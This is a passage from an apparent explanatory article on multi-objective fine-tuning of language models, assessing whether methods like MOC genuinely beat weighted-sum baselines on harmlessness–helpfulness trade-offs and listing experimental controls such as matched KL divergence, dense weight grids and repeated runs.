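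For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 10.22, compared with 9.05 for separate models trained on weighted sums. The comparison favours MOC because it had 11 preference vectors and the weighted sums had five. On the straight line used earlier to explain hypervolume, going from five to 11 models raised hypervolume by 20%, more than MOC's 13% advantage, though the size of this effect depends on the reference point. MOC's models were also further apart on average (1.60 against 1.11), which extra points on the same curve wouldn't explain.

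He and colleagues also checked whether the models' rewards followed the order of their weights. The rank correlation was 1.00 for both MOC and the weighted sums, so the five weighted-sum models moved steadily from one goal to the other. This is some evidence against a jump across a deep dent in the front, although five points are too few to rule one out.

### Controls that would identify a dent

To attribute a gain to the shape of the front, an experiment needs to rule out differences in training, measurement and luck:

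- **Compute and KL divergence.** Both methods should have the same training budget, including the runs used for tuning, and their models should be equally far from the reference model.
- **A dense grid of weights.** *SURF* measures the distances between neighbouring models and chooses new weights to even them out. If this fills the gap, the original grid was too coarse.
- **Mixtures.** The new model should face a coin flip between the nearest weighted-sum models on either side. If it scores above their chord, some weighted sum prefers it to both. If it scores below, it may lie in a dent, but it is useful only to someone who values each response separately.
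- **An independent evaluator.** Human raters or a model not used in training should score all the models, including the weighted-sum sweep.
- **Repeated runs.** The gain should be larger than the difference between runs with the same settings.

The table shows what the four main comparisons included. A dash means that the paper's main text doesn't give the detail.

| Study | Fixed-weight baseline | KL penalty | Evaluator | Repeated runs |
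|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Three weightings | β = 0.001 in the first GRPO experiment | Rules on test problems | Three in the first REINFORCE experiment, with the fastest reported |
| Li and colleagues | At least four weights | β = 0.05 for all methods | Training reward models for the sweep | – |
| He and Maghsudi | A fixed weighted sum | – | Training rewards | Eight for GPT-2 |
| He and colleagues | Five weights | – | Reward models | – |

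None of these comparisons includes mixtures of the end models or matches the models' KL divergence. Li and colleagues used the same β, but that doesn't ensure equal KL. In their first REINFORCE experiment, Lu and colleagues reported the fastest of three runs for every method. This treats the methods equally but hides the variation between runs that would show whether a gain was due to chance.

A check that takes less compute could start from the model trained with the new method. The developer would continue training it on a weighted sum, with the weight that matches the slope of the curve at that point. If the model stays where it is, training on a weighted sum can maintain that compromise, and the earlier run failed to find it. If the model drifts to one side while the sum keeps rising, that is evidence of a dent in the curve, provided the KL divergence stays the same.

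### An earlier dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers had a similar argument about networks that learn several tasks at once. In 2022, Xin and colleagues found that specialised multi-task optimisers gained little over well-tuned weighted sums. In 2023, Hu and colleagues proved that weighted sums can miss parts of the front when the network is small. Li and colleagues cite this result as a reason to move beyond weighted sums for language models.

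The two findings are compatible, since a limit on some small networks may have little effect on the larger networks used in practice. A single language model can also often approximate a mixture of two others, which gives it an advantage over networks that make one fixed prediction for each input. The 2022 result is more useful for judging new training methods, because it shows how much of an apparent gain can disappear when researchers tune the weighted sum with equal care.
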